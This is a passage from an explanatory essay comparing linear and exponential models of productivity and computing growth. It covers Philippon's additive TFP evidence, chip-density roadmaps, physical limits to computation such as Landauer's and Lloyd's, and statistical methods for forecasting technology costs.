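where b is a constant increment. If US TFP in 1947 equals 1, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That was 2.5 per cent growth at first, but after 40 years TFP had doubled and the same increment was only 1.25 per cent. The line reaches 1.9 in 1983 and 2.8 in 2019, whereas an exponential through the 1947 and 1983 values would have reached 3.6. Economists have long puzzled over why US productivity growth slowed. If growth is additive, a falling percentage is what they should have expected.

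Philippon tested how well the two models forecast TFP. For each year, he estimated the recent trend from earlier data, extended it 10 or 20 years ahead, and compared the result with actual TFP. For the United States between 1947 and 2019, the additive forecasts were typically off by 4.7 per cent of average TFP at 10 years and 6.9 per cent at 20 years, while the exponential forecasts were off by 6.4 and 11.2 per cent.

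A short series can favour the wrong model by luck, so he also simulated 5,000 economies that grew exponentially, with as much random variation as the American economy. The additive model had such a large lead at ten years in only about 2 per cent of them, and in about 4 per cent of those whose growth happened to slow down. But all the simulated economies had the same constant trend rate, so the result is better evidence against growth at a constant percentage rate than against exponential growth whose rate drifts downwards.

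The same comparison in 23 countries, with data back to 1890, gave ten-year errors that were 30 to 60 per cent larger for the exponential model. Some of those countries were catching up with richer ones, and growth usually slows as that gap closes, whether growth at the frontier is linear or exponential. The United States is therefore the more informative case.

A single straight line doesn't fit the longer record. Philippon traced the world's technological frontier back to the sixteenth century, using British income per person before 1930 and American TFP after that. He found that the yearly increment jumped at three dates. The levels he gives imply the growth rates in the last column.

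| Period | Yearly increment (level in 1930 = 1) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.001 | 0.3% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.005 | 0.7% |
| 1930–2019 | 0.042 | 1.7% |

He attributes the jumps to technologies that improve many industries at once, such as electricity and the combustion engine around 1930. The break in 1650 is the most doubtful, because he had no figures for hours worked and people may have been working more. Growth was roughly linear within each period but faster than exponential across them, since even the average percentage growth rate rose each time. Extending the present line into the future therefore assumes that no new break will come.

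### What the 2026 paper changed

*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) extends the data to 2022 and addresses the objection that a line with a break fits better than a single exponential because it has more adjustable parts. It gives both models the same number of breaks and, in one variant, gives the exponential model an extra one. The additive model still performs better.

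The other objection is that the exponential model in the new paper scores badly partly because it predicts too much random variation, and not only because its trend has the wrong shape. The model assumes that shocks grow with the level of TFP, but yearly changes in US TFP were about as large before the Second World War as after it, even though the level had risen a great deal. A simpler test that compares only the central forecasts removes this effect. With TFP in 1890 set to 1, the typical ten-year error was 0.26 for the additive model and 0.40 for the exponential one.

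The main analysis starts with a 90 per cent probability that the exponential model is the better one, then updates it with each year's data. The probability changes little until the 1970s, partly because the jump around 1930 makes a line look like an upward curve. After that, the probability of the additive model rises to nearly 100 per cent, apart from a short dip in the 2000s. Robert Solow, who founded this field, had only data from 1909 to 1949, on which neither model has a clear advantage.

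The conclusions have become more modest. The summary of the 2022 paper described TFP growth across countries as "actually linear". In the National Bureau of Economic Research version of the new paper, Jones and colleagues claim that US growth is "conditionally additive", meaning that the next increment doesn't get larger just because the level is higher, though it can change for other reasons. They also admit that there are "models with weaker convexity that we could not reject", so TFP may curve upwards a little. China's record is ambiguous because its growth took off around 1980. One of the 23 countries also goes against the pattern, but the paper's text names Ireland while its table of errors points to Greece.

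Professional forecasters' ten-year predictions of US productivity are new but limited evidence for linear growth. They look much more like the additive model than the exponential one, but the two models barely differ over ten years: at 1 per cent a year, exponential growth adds 10.5 per cent and linear growth adds 10 per cent. No forecaster can be precise enough to distinguish the two, so the predictions mainly show that professionals expected slow growth.

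### Do new ideas add or multiply?

Standard theories produce exponential growth by assuming that the number of ideas within reach is proportional to the number already discovered. If the number within reach depends only on the number of people, each year adds the same amount. Philippon finds the first assumption implausible. If the jump of 1930 had come 20 years earlier, US output today would be twice as high under the exponential model, because the early gain would have multiplied everything that followed. Under the additive model it would be about 15 per cent higher, which seems easier to believe.

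In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. On this account, Moore's law lasted because the industry kept increasing its research effort.

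An equation that Charles Jones, one of the four, had proposed in 1995 connects this finding with Philippon's:

dA/dt = L × A^φ,

where L is the number of researchers and φ measures how much existing technology helps them make the next advance. With a fixed number of researchers, φ = 1 gives exponential growth and φ = 0 gives a line. Philippon's results imply a φ of about zero for the economy as a whole.

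φ must be much higher for chips. Density that doubles every two years for 43 years, roughly the period Bloom and colleagues studied, rises about 3-million-fold. To keep the percentage growth rate constant, L has to grow in proportion to A^(1−φ). If φ were zero, the industry would have needed 3 million times as many researchers, but it needed only 18 times as many, so φ is about 0.8.

Bloom's result is evidence that exponential growth in chips now takes more researchers to sustain, but also evidence against the linear model of chips. If the number of researchers stopped growing, the same equation implies that each doubling would take about 14 per cent longer than the one before, but density would still rise 1,000-fold in about 42 years. Philippon and his co-authors add that their own model doesn't explain why research has become less productive. Some critics argue that Bloom's result depends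 on how one measures productivity.

### TFP is a poor guide to computing

TFP covers hairdressing, farming and construction as well as electronics, so slow-improving industries can hold down the total however quickly computers improve. It is also a residual, so it includes the effects of regulation, better management and any mistakes in measuring capital. Some of the benefit of computing doesn't appear in TFP at all. If statisticians adjust for quality, they count a firm's faster computers as additional capital and attribute the extra output to that capital instead of to TFP.

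Linear growth is also much easier to recognise in computing than in TFP. Philippon calculates that a line and an exponential become clearly distinguishable after roughly √(2nσ)/b years, where b is the initial growth rate, σ the typical measurement error and n the number of such errors that must separate the two forecasts. With 2 per cent annual growth, a 1 per cent error and n = 2, this takes ten years. With 35 per cent annual growth, it takes less than two years, even if the error is ten times as large.

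Price-performance has clearly failed this test for linearity. If GPU speed per dollar had grown linearly from 2006, starting at its measured rate of one doubling every 2.5 years, its growth would have slowed to about 5 per cent a year by 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI chips grew far faster, at 49 per cent a year, from 2023 to 2025. The trend would have to change sharply, starting now, to become linear.

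The breaks are another reason the additive model need not mean slow progress. Philippon puts the chance of a new one at no more than 1 per cent a year, which still means up to 18 per cent over 20 years. A break as large as the one in 1930, relative to the level of technology at the time, would multiply today's yearly increment by about five, raising TFP growth from 0.9 to 4.4 per cent a year. His model cannot predict when the next break will come or how large it will be.

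### Vinding on falling growth rates

In *The future of growth* (2017), the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues, without relying on TFP, that growth is slowing. The world economy has doubled three times since 1965, while its growth rate has fallen from about 6 per cent a year to about 3 per cent. Before then, the growth rate had always been higher after three doublings, apart from brief fluctuations. He says computing grew fastest around 1990 to 2005 and scientific publishing around 2000 to 2010. He thinks physical limits must eventually bring all these growth rates close to zero.

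Vinding regards it as a serious possibility, rather than the most likely one, that peak growth is already behind us. He also takes seriously the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that the economy could enter a new phase in which it doubles within weeks.

His figures support falling growth rates, but not linear growth. If the world economy had grown by the same amount each year since 1965, its growth rate would have fallen from 6 per cent to 0.75 per cent by the time it was eight times as large. At 3 per cent growth, an economy that size adds four times as much each year as it did in 1965. Philippon's model allows for some of this, because capital accumulates as technology improves, so output per hour curves upwards even when TFP doesn't. Population growth makes total output curve upwards more.

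### When usefulness follows the logarithm of computing power

Exponential computing and linear progress can both be real if people get less and less out of each additional unit of computing. In 1999 Theo Claasen, then chief technology officer of Philips Semiconductors, proposed as a rule of thumb that the usefulness of a technology is the logarithm of its technical performance:

usefulness = log(technology).

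If a computer's power doubles every two years, it is 2^(t/2) times today's level after t years. Under Claasen's law, usefulness is the logarithm of power. The base-2 logarithm of 2^(t/2) is t/2, so usefulness rises linearly, by one unit every two years. This could explain why a new computer seems somewhat better than the old one, rather than several times better, even when Moore's law holds.

The idea that usefulness grows with the logarithm of computing power is hard to test because there is no agreed unit of usefulness. Under this rule, "twice as useful" has no fixed meaning, because percentage gains depend on the unit used to measure computing power. Going from 128 to 256 megabytes of memory raises the base-2 logarithm from 7 to 8, a gain of 14 per cent. In kilobytes, the same change raises it from 17 to 18, a gain of 6 per cent. Some uses also have thresholds, so a small increase in speed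 can turn a computer that was useless for video calls into one that can replace a journey.

If the law is roughly right, the linear productivity growth in Philippon's evidence would depend on exponential improvement in the underlying technology. Linear growth in computing power would produce much less than linear progress, since each doubling would take twice as long as the last. If computing power kept rising at today's absolute rate, the first doubling would take 2.9 years, the second 5.8, the third 11.5 and the fourth 23. Those four doublings, each adding one step in usefulness, would take about 43 years in total, compared with eight under Moore's law.

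### How long a 1,000-fold gain takes on each path

Suppose the computing a dollar buys has been doubling every two years. Over the past year it rose by 29% of today's level, and if the doubling continued, it would rise by 41% of today's level over the next. The current rate is about 35% of today's level per year, and on the linear path computing per dollar keeps rising by that amount every year.

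The table compares this with continued doubling and two other paths. In the first, each doubling takes six months longer than the last, which is close to what Bloom's figures imply for a fixed number of researchers. The second is an S-curve that levels off at 100 times today's computing per dollar, a ceiling chosen only for illustration.

| | Doubling every two years | Each doubling takes six months longer | Constant yearly increment | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 |
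|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level after 10 years | 32 | 13 | 4.5 | 24 |
| Level after 20 years | 1,024 | 69 | 7.9 | 91 |
| Time to a 10-fold gain | 6.6 years | 8.6 years | 26 years | 6.9 years |
| Time to a 100-fold gain | 13 years | 23 years | 286 years | never |
| Time to a 1,000-fold gain | 20 years | 42 years | about 2,880 years | never |

Over any period that matters for planning, the linear path is the slowest of the four, even though it has no ceiling. The S-curve reaches a 50-fold gain in 13 years, while the linear path takes 141 years. A forecaster who predicts that growth will stop may therefore expect far more computing by 2040 than one who predicts linear growth.

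The gap between the first two columns is also large, but it widens slowly. A lengthening doubling time delays a 10-fold gain by only two years and a 1,000-fold gain by 22. This kind of slowdown does not much affect forecasts that need only a further 10- to 100-fold gain.

All these figures describe what one dollar buys. The total stock of hardware can grow faster, because companies keep the chips they bought earlier. If spending is constant and price-performance rises by equal amounts, each year's purchases exceed the previous year's by the same amount, and their sum grows roughly with the square of time. Suppose spending was constant in the past as well and nobody scraps old chips. With today's stock as 1 and g = 0.35, the stock after t years is

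S(t) = 1 + gt + (gt)²/2.

The stock of computing power is about 10 times today's level after ten years and 32 times after 20. It reaches 100 times after 38 years, instead of the 286 that linear growth would take. This faster growth depends on keeping old machines in use. If owners scrap chips after six years, the stock consists only of the last six years' purchases and soon returns to linear growth.

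### Has chip density been growing linearly since 2010?

Some press reports, based on a roadmap from the research centre imec, claim that growth in chip manufacturing is already linear. Mujtaba writes in *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won’t Arrive Till 2034, Logic Roadmap Highlights 2D FETs* that logic density grew by 50 per cent a year from 1998 to 2010, that the area of SRAM therefore halved every year, and that the industry has been approaching "linear scaling" since then. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber also gives the 50 per cent figure and describes a linear phase.

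These numbers are inconsistent, because density that grows 50 per cent a year rises 130-fold in 12 years, while an area that halves every year shrinks 4,096-fold. The area would shrink 64-fold if it halved every two years, which was the normal pace at the time and is probably what imec meant. Mujtaba also explains linear scaling as the absence of any significant scaling, which would be a flat line rather than a rising one.

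SRAM also can't stand in for logic, which kept shrinking after SRAM cells had almost stopped. TechInsights dates the slowdown to 2018 for SRAM and 2023 for a basic logic cell, both well after 2010, though the 2023 date relied partly on its own projection for 3 nm.

In its account of the roadmap, imec describes scaling through finer printing alone as "slowing down", which could still mean exponential growth at a slower rate. A slide by imec researcher Samavedam in *Innovations to Enable Future Logic* shows the number of transistors per chip still following Moore's law up to 2020, although this number can grow faster than density.

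Two data points can't show whether growth is linear or exponential, because a line and an exponential curve can both pass through any two rising points. PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap predicts true 10 nm silicon won't arrive until 2039* gives 1.1 billion transistors for an Intel desktop chip in 2011 and just under 18 billion for a recent one. That could be a doubling about every three and a half years or an increase of more than a billion transistors a year. Halfway through the period, the count would have been 4.4 billion if growth was exponential and 9.5 billion if it was linear.

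Between two shared end points, a straight line lies above an exponential, because the exponential grows fastest at the end. Calling the past 15 years linear would therefore imply that buyers got their extra transistors earlier than on a slow exponential, not that progress was worse overall. The exponential rises above the line only after the end point.

The same comparison works for imec's plans. Multiplying the two cell dimensions that Shilov lists for each node gives the footprint of a basic logic cell. By these figures, density would rise 3.2-fold from the 2 nm node in 2025 to the 0.3 nm node in 2038.

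| Year | Density planned by imec | Line with the same ends | Exponential with the same ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2028 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 2033 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 2038 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The plan is closer to the exponential than to the line, and even falls below the exponential. Density would grow by about 7 per cent a year up to 2028 and by more than 11 per cent a year after 2033. The plan is weak evidence of what manufacturers will achieve, because people are more easily optimistic about distant nodes than about the next one. But imec's engineers evidently aren't planning for equal increments.

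### What people would notice in a linear world

Hardly anyone would notice a shift to linear growth at first. After two years on the linear path, a dollar would buy 1.7 times as much computing as today, compared with twice as much on the exponential path. A shortage of memory chips or a change in Nvidia's profit margins could easily hide a difference of that size. After five years the figures would be 2.7 and 5.7, and the difference would be easy to see.

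Ordinary users would have less and less reason to replace a working machine. If price-performance doubles every two years, a new computer does four times as much per dollar as a four-year-old one. Under linear growth, that advantage would shrink to about 1.5 times after ten years and 1.2 times after 20. Phones and laptops would become more like refrigerators, which people replace when they break. Programs that are too slow today might stay too slow for decades unless someone rewrote them, so careful programming would be more valuable.

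AI developers could no longer count on an expensive model becoming cheap to train. With unchanged software, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $3 million after ten years of continued doubling and about $100,000 after 20. On the linear path, it would cost $22 million after ten years and almost $13 million after 20. Small laboratories and universities would therefore stay further behind the leaders, unless better software made up the difference.

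Budgets for larger models would have to grow almost in proportion to the computing power they use. If energy efficiency improved along the same linear trend, electricity would become a serious constraint too. A company that wanted 100 times today's computing power in ten years would need 22 times as much electricity, compared with about three times as much if efficiency kept doubling every two years.

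Slow progress would have one financial advantage for these companies, because their equipment would keep its value. Today a five-year-old chip does about 18 per cent as much computing per dollar of its original price as a new one. After 20 years of linear growth, a five-year-old chip would do 78 per cent as much. A data centre could then keep its chips until they wore out. If that extended their working life from five years to ten, the hardware cost per year of use would halve, though a developer could make this saving only once.

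## How far computing is from its physical limits

A forecast that growth will level off depends on a limit, and physics sets several that are far apart. Some apply only to the silicon transistors and metal wires in today's chips, while others apply to anything that computes. At recent rates of improvement, conventional chips could reach their limit on energy efficiency in the late 2030s. Doubling could continue for more than two centuries before reaching the ultimate limits.

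### Tunnelling through thin barriers

In a very small transistor, electrons leak through the barrier as well as over it. An electron behaves like a wave that fades inside a barrier instead of stopping at its surface, so it has some chance of appearing on the other side. Physicists call this tunnelling. The chance is roughly

P ≈ e^(−2d√(2mφ)/ħ),

where d is the thickness of the barrier, φ its height above the electron's energy, m the electron's effective mass in the material and ħ the reduced Planck constant. Because d is in the exponent, halving the thickness turns a one-in-a-million chance into one in a thousand.

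Tunnelling first became a serious problem in the gate insulator, which was only about 1.2 nm thick by the mid-2000s. Manufacturers replaced the silicon dioxide with a hafnium compound, which can be thicker and still give the gate the same control over the channel. The next problem is tunnelling along the channel, from source to drain. According to *Основа наших технологий*, an overview from the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал, this becomes severe in silicon when the channel is shorter than about 10 nm. Channels are still longer than that, and neighbouring gates on a "2 nm" chip are 45 to 50 nm apart.

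Tunnelling happens in every material, but the shortest usable channel varies because m and φ differ between materials. Some transistors depend on tunnelling. In *nanoscale makes a power play*, Greengard describes an MIT design in which tunnelling carries the current when the switch is on. Jesús del Alamo, the senior researcher on the project, thinks such devices could be smaller than probably any transistor yet demonstrated. So far the p-type version performs worse than the n-type, and ordinary logic circuits need both.

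### Thermal noise and the smallest reliable switch

Heat makes everything in a chip jitter. The chance that this jitter supplies energy E at a given moment is about e^(−E/kT), where kT is the typical thermal energy, 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A switch whose energy barrier is only a few times kT would turn on and off at random.

The required height of the barrier depends on how many chances there are to fail. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If each transistor has one chance to fail per cycle, the error rates are as follows.

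| Barrier | Energy | Errors on one chip | Errors on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 kT | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J | 620 a second | 62 million a second |
| 60 kT | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ J | one in 9 days | one in 8 seconds |
| 70 kT | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ J | one in 550 years | one in 2 days |
| 100 kT | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ J | practically none | practically none |

In MIRI's 2014 interview *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing*, DeBenedictis, a supercomputing researcher, gives the same range of 40 to 100 kT, depending on how reliable the switch must be. Error correction would allow a lower barrier, but the extra circuits it needs also use energy.

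This energy requirement leads to a minimum gate length, because a smaller gate stores less energy at the same voltage. Asterisk cites a 2015 estimate of 4 to 5 nm and predicts that the industry will get there by about 2030. That date looks much too early, because the industry roadmap published in 2022 projects that the distance between gates will fall only from 48 nm to 38 nm by 2037. The minimum length is also uncertain, since other estimates range from 0.5 to 3 nm.

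The minimum energy is the same for any switch at room temperature, but the minimum length depends on the material, because some semiconductors hold more energy in the same space. A team at Tsinghua University has reported a graphene and molybdenum disulfide transistor with a 0.34 nm gate. In Live Science's *How small can a transistor get?*, researchers Anton Persson and Tara Peña say a single atom can already control a current in the laboratory, but the rest of the device is much larger. They expect silicon transistors to keep shrinking for the next decade, but more slowly, and say that making billions of tiny transistors reliably and cheaply is often much harder than making one.

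### Thinner wires resist more

The resistance of a wire is proportional to its length divided by its cross-sectional area. If a new node makes a wire 0.7 times as wide and 0.7 times as high, its area halves and its resistance per millimetre doubles, while its capacitance per millimetre hardly changes. A signal's delay depends on resistance times capacitance, so the delay doubles in a wire that crosses the whole chip. A short wire that shrinks along with everything else keeps the same delay, but the transistors at its ends have become faster, so the wire accounts for a larger share of the total delay than before.

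Copper also becomes a worse conductor in wires narrower than about 40 nm, because electrons collide more often with the wire's surfaces. The finest wires on current chips are less than half that wide. This limit comes from the metal, not the silicon, so manufacturers can postpone it by using other metals or shorter connections.

Wires also use a lot of energy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a 16-bit calculation uses about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and that fetching one bit from DRAM uses about 5 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as the calculation. The capacitance of on-chip wires stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022, and better insulation between the wires could reduce it by a factor of four at most.

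### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing a bit must release at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat. A bit can be in one of two states, and erasing it forces both into the same state. The memory then has half as many possible arrangements, so its entropy falls by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much, which takes kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule would pay for 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures, as MeteoWeb's *Il limite termodinamico del calcolo* (2026) calculates. Nothing in the argument mentions transistors, so it would apply equally to vacuum tubes or to a technology nobody has invented yet.

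Nvidia's B200 uses about 0.44 picojoules per 16-bit operation, roughly 150 million times Landauer's limit. That ratio overstates the inefficiency, because each operation requires many transistors to switch. Ho and colleagues' figures suggest that a simple 16-bit multiplier would have about 4,800 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch each time. Divided among those 480 transistors, the energy is about 320,000 times the limit for each switch. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that an October 2026 analysis by Volkan Gurses in MIT Technology Review also puts today's chips less than six orders of magnitude above the limit.

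Practical circuits can't get close to the Landauer limit of kT ln 2 by ordinary means. An energy barrier that low would fail half the time, since e^(−ln 2) is one half, and making it reliable raises the energy by a factor of 60 to 140. Wires add much more energy. In 2014 DeBenedictis put the final value on the industry roadmap at about 50,000 kT, including wires of typical length.

Cooling the chip saves less energy than the formula suggests, because refrigeration also uses energy. TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* reports a superconducting memory bit that works at 4.2 kelvin and uses an estimated five times Landauer's limit at that temperature. The estimate relies on simulations, and one of the paper's three reviewers opposed publication. Even if the estimate is right, a perfect refrigerator in a room at 300 kelvin would raise the total to five times the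 room-temperature limit, and real refrigerators need considerably more energy.

A computer can avoid Landauer's limit by not erasing information. In reversible logic, the inputs of each step can be worked out from its outputs, so the circuit can recover most of the energy it used to charge its wires. The energy lost to resistance in each operation is roughly proportional to speed, so halving it means running at about half the speed and using twice as many chips for the same amount of computing. Sending information may also unavoidably produce heat. An announcement on SoylentNews describes a 2025 study by Abhishek Yadav and David Wolpert that derived a minimum for noisy channels, contrary to an earlier view that communication could in principle produce no heat.

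### About 200-fold left for conventional chips

Ho and colleagues, two of them at Epoch AI and the third also at MIT, estimated how efficient conventional chips could become. Almost all chips use CMOS technology, which builds logic from paired n-type and p-type transistors. The model adds the energy of the switches to the energy of the wires:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²,

where Q is the energy per switch, N the number of switches per operation, C the capacitance of a metre of wire, L the length of wire per switch and V the supply voltage. Leakage turned out to be too small to matter in most cases.

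| | Chips today | Range assumed at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ J | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Wire capacitance | 200 pF per metre | 20 to 200 pF per metre |
| Wire length per switch | 240 nm | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.7 V | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

The estimated range for N is 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit operation. The low figure is for a bare multiplier of 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch. The high figure allows for control circuits. A computer program then drew random values from all these ranges many times. The central result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, equivalent to about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations. That is 207 times as efficient as the H100, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five either way.

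Lowering the voltage is one of the larger ways to save energy, because the energy used in the wires is proportional to the square of the voltage. Going from 0.7 to 0.2 volts would cut it by a factor of 12. In theory a transistor can work at 36 millivolts, but its "on" current would then be only about four times its "off" current, which is too small a difference for complex circuits. Low voltage also makes transistors slower. Ho and colleagues estimate that the electricity to run a $30,000 H100 for five years costs only about $3,000, so at present a company would lose more from slower chips than it would save on power.

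The B200 has already achieved some of the 207-fold gain, leaving about 130-fold. At the recent improvement of 40 per cent a year, chips would reach the limit 14 or 15 years after the B200, in about 2038. The uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction puts the date between 2034 and 2043. However, these ranges are largely the judgement of three people, and the estimated limit is optimistic because the model leaves out the energy used to move data over long distances to and from memory.

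A limit on energy efficiency also limits price-performance. If the H100 became free, its electricity would still cost $3,000, so a dollar could buy only about 11 times as much computing as it does now. If the chip also became 207 times as efficient, a dollar could buy about 2,200 times as much, or 11 doublings. Further gains would require cheaper electricity or a technology that the estimate excludes, such as reversible logic, optical connections or carbon nanotubes.

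This ceiling is still high for training runs. A data centre that delivered one gigawatt to chips at the limit and used them at 40 per cent of their peak speed could perform about 10³⁰ FLOP in 100 days, 2,000 times as much as the largest known training run, that of Grok 4.

### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed of a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system with energy E can change from one distinct state to another, which gives a maximum of 2E/πħ operations per second. The most energy a kilogram can supply is mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the limit is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. A computer running at this limit would be a plasma at around a billion degrees.

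Lloyd found that exponential growth could in principle bring the computers of his time to this limit in about 250 years. The machines he compared were some 40 orders of magnitude apart, or 133 doublings, which implies a doubling roughly every 1.9 years. The gap in speed is now about 35 orders of magnitude, the figure Gurses also gives. The table compares this gap with the gaps to the two energy limits, all measured from the B200.

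| Limit | Remaining gain | Doublings | Time at one doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of CMOS chips, central estimate | 130-fold | 7 | 14 years |
| Landauer's limit at room temperature | 320,000-fold | 18 | 37 years |
| Speed of Lloyd's laptop | 2 × 10³⁵-fold | 118 | 235 years |

Google DeepMind concluded in 2025 that these physical limits are too distant to affect AI timelines. This is clearly right for Lloyd's limit. Even the CMOS limit probably comes too late to affect a ten-year forecast, but it could affect one that relies on computing getting cheaper until 2050.

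Lloyd's number is a poor guide to what anyone could build because it ignores heat. A machine that draws 1,000 watts at room temperature can erase at most 3.5 × 10²³ bits a second, about 27 orders of magnitude below the speed of the ultimate laptop. Engineers would need large-scale reversible computing to get beyond this limit without more power.

### Growth can stop far from a limit or continue past one

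Heat stalled clock speeds around 2004, although Lloyd's limit was more than 30 orders of magnitude away. Being far from the ultimate limit shows only that physics allows further growth. Engineers still need a way to achieve it that customers will pay for. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) finds that shrinking transistors has nearly stopped providing cost and energy advantages. *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) reports that, in data up to 2025, the number of transistors per processor has fallen behind the pace of doubling every two years. Koomey still thinks engineers can shrink switches further if companies change their technology, organisation and business models.

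A nearby limit is equally weak evidence that growth will stop, because engineers can change the device. In the early 2000s, the industry predicted in its roadmap that leakage would dominate processors' power use by the end of the decade. Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 measurement in which leakage was below 2 per cent of power use. They credit the upright-fin transistors of the 2010s with reducing leakage by orders of magnitude, though some of the earlier improvement must have come from other changes, such as better gate insulators.

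Replacing silicon switches altogether would be harder. Perkowitz's *The physics of novel computation* surveys magnetic, optical and brain-inspired machines, and each has limits. Optical switches, for example, can be extremely fast, but the channels that guide the light must be hundreds of nanometres wide, so a chip can hold far fewer of them.

New devices also take a long time to reach the factory. The fin transistor took more than ten years to get from the laboratory to mass production, even though it was still made of silicon. If CMOS efficiency levels off around 2038, a successor would probably have to be working in a laboratory by the mid-2020s to arrive in time. Several candidates are, but no one has yet shown that any of them can do the work of a whole processor at a competitive price.

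## How well computing trends and their end have been predicted

Physical limits allow more growth but don't determine how much of it engineers will achieve. Most forecasters have used simpler methods, either extending a past trend or naming an obstacle that will stop it. Researchers have tested trend extrapolation on dozens of technologies and know roughly how large its errors are. Nobody has tested predictions of a trend's end as thoroughly, but the dates given in several well-known ones have now passed.

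### Cost as a random walk with drift

The usual way to extend a trend is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of cost. This treats any departure from the line as temporary, so after a bad year the forecaster expects cost to return to the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assumed instead that a bad year shifts the whole future path. If y(t) is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year t, their model is

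y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t),

where μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift.

A forecast τ years ahead can go wrong for two reasons. New shocks accumulate, which adds τK² to the expected squared error. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from m past yearly changes, and any mistake in it grows with every year of the forecast, which adds τ²K²/m. Together they give

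expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m).

Farmer and Lafond collected cost data for 66 technologies, from beer and industrial chemicals to solar panels and transistors, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each possible starting year, they estimated the trend from the previous five changes in cost and forecast up to 20 years ahead without using later data. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened.

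The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because good years tend to follow good years, which the simple model ignores. When the model included a correlation between neighbouring shocks, it matched the errors well. In forecasts of more than 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, though few of the series were long enough to test this.

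### A forecast for computing, with its error band

The longest computing series in the data covers 38 years of transistor costs, with a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24. This drift means costs fell 39 per cent a year, so the central forecast is that transistors become about 150 times cheaper in ten years (e⁵ ≈ 148).

The 38 years of data contain 37 yearly changes, so the term τ + τ²/m in the error band is 10 + 100/37 = 12.7. Multiplying the square root of 12.7 by 0.24 gives a standard deviation of 0.86, which the correlation between shocks raises to 1.15. About 95 per cent of outcomes should lie within two standard deviations, or 2.3. Since e^2.3 is about 10, the forecast is a 150-fold gain, give or take a factor of ten.

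The same method gives a rough forecast for GPUs, whose speed per dollar doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, a drift of 0.28 a year. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also noisier, with the noise, K, roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement. For GPUs this gives a K of 0.23.

| | Gain in 10 years | 95% range | Gain in 20 years | 95% range |
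|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per dollar | 150-fold | 15 to 1,500 | 22,000-fold | 590 to 820,000 |
| GPU speed per dollar | 16-fold | 1.3 to 200 | 256-fold | 3.6 to 18,000 |

If GPU speed per dollar kept rising by today's absolute amount each year, it would be 3.8 times as high after ten years and 6.5 times after 20. Both values lie inside the GPU range, so a forecaster can't rule out linear growth from the past trend alone.

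The forecast range for transistor cost, by contrast, is probably too narrow. Ten years without a fall in cost would be more than four standard deviations from the central forecast, and has a probability of less than one in 100,000 under the model. Yet cost per transistor has fallen only slowly, or not at all, since the 28 nm node. The comparison is rough because the old series probably averages over many kinds of chip, including memory. But the model assumes a constant drift, and the drift changed when shrinking a transistor stopped making it much cheaper.

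Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break. Several did in their data, and the resulting errors count towards the band. However, they used the whole record to decide which technologies had improved enough to include. This excluded nuclear power, for example, because its costs rose. A forecaster in the early years of nuclear power couldn't have known to leave it out, so real forecasts are likely to be somewhat worse than those in this test.

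### Does progress come with time or with production?

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who was studying aircraft manufacturing, proposed that cost depends on how many units manufacturers have ever made. Wright's law is

C = a × X^(−w),

where C is the cost of a unit, X is cumulative production, and a and w are constants. Each doubling of X cuts the cost by the same percentage. Researchers often compare this with a broad version of Moore's law, in which the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of how much manufacturers produce. If Wright is right, buying more of a technology makes it improve faster.

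In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six formulas on 62 technologies by forecasting from past dates. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula based only on annual production did worse at short horizons. A formula combining Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

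Their forecast for solar power shows how quickly uncertainty grows. Using data up to 2009, they expected electricity from home solar panels to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, within a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, within a factor of about five.

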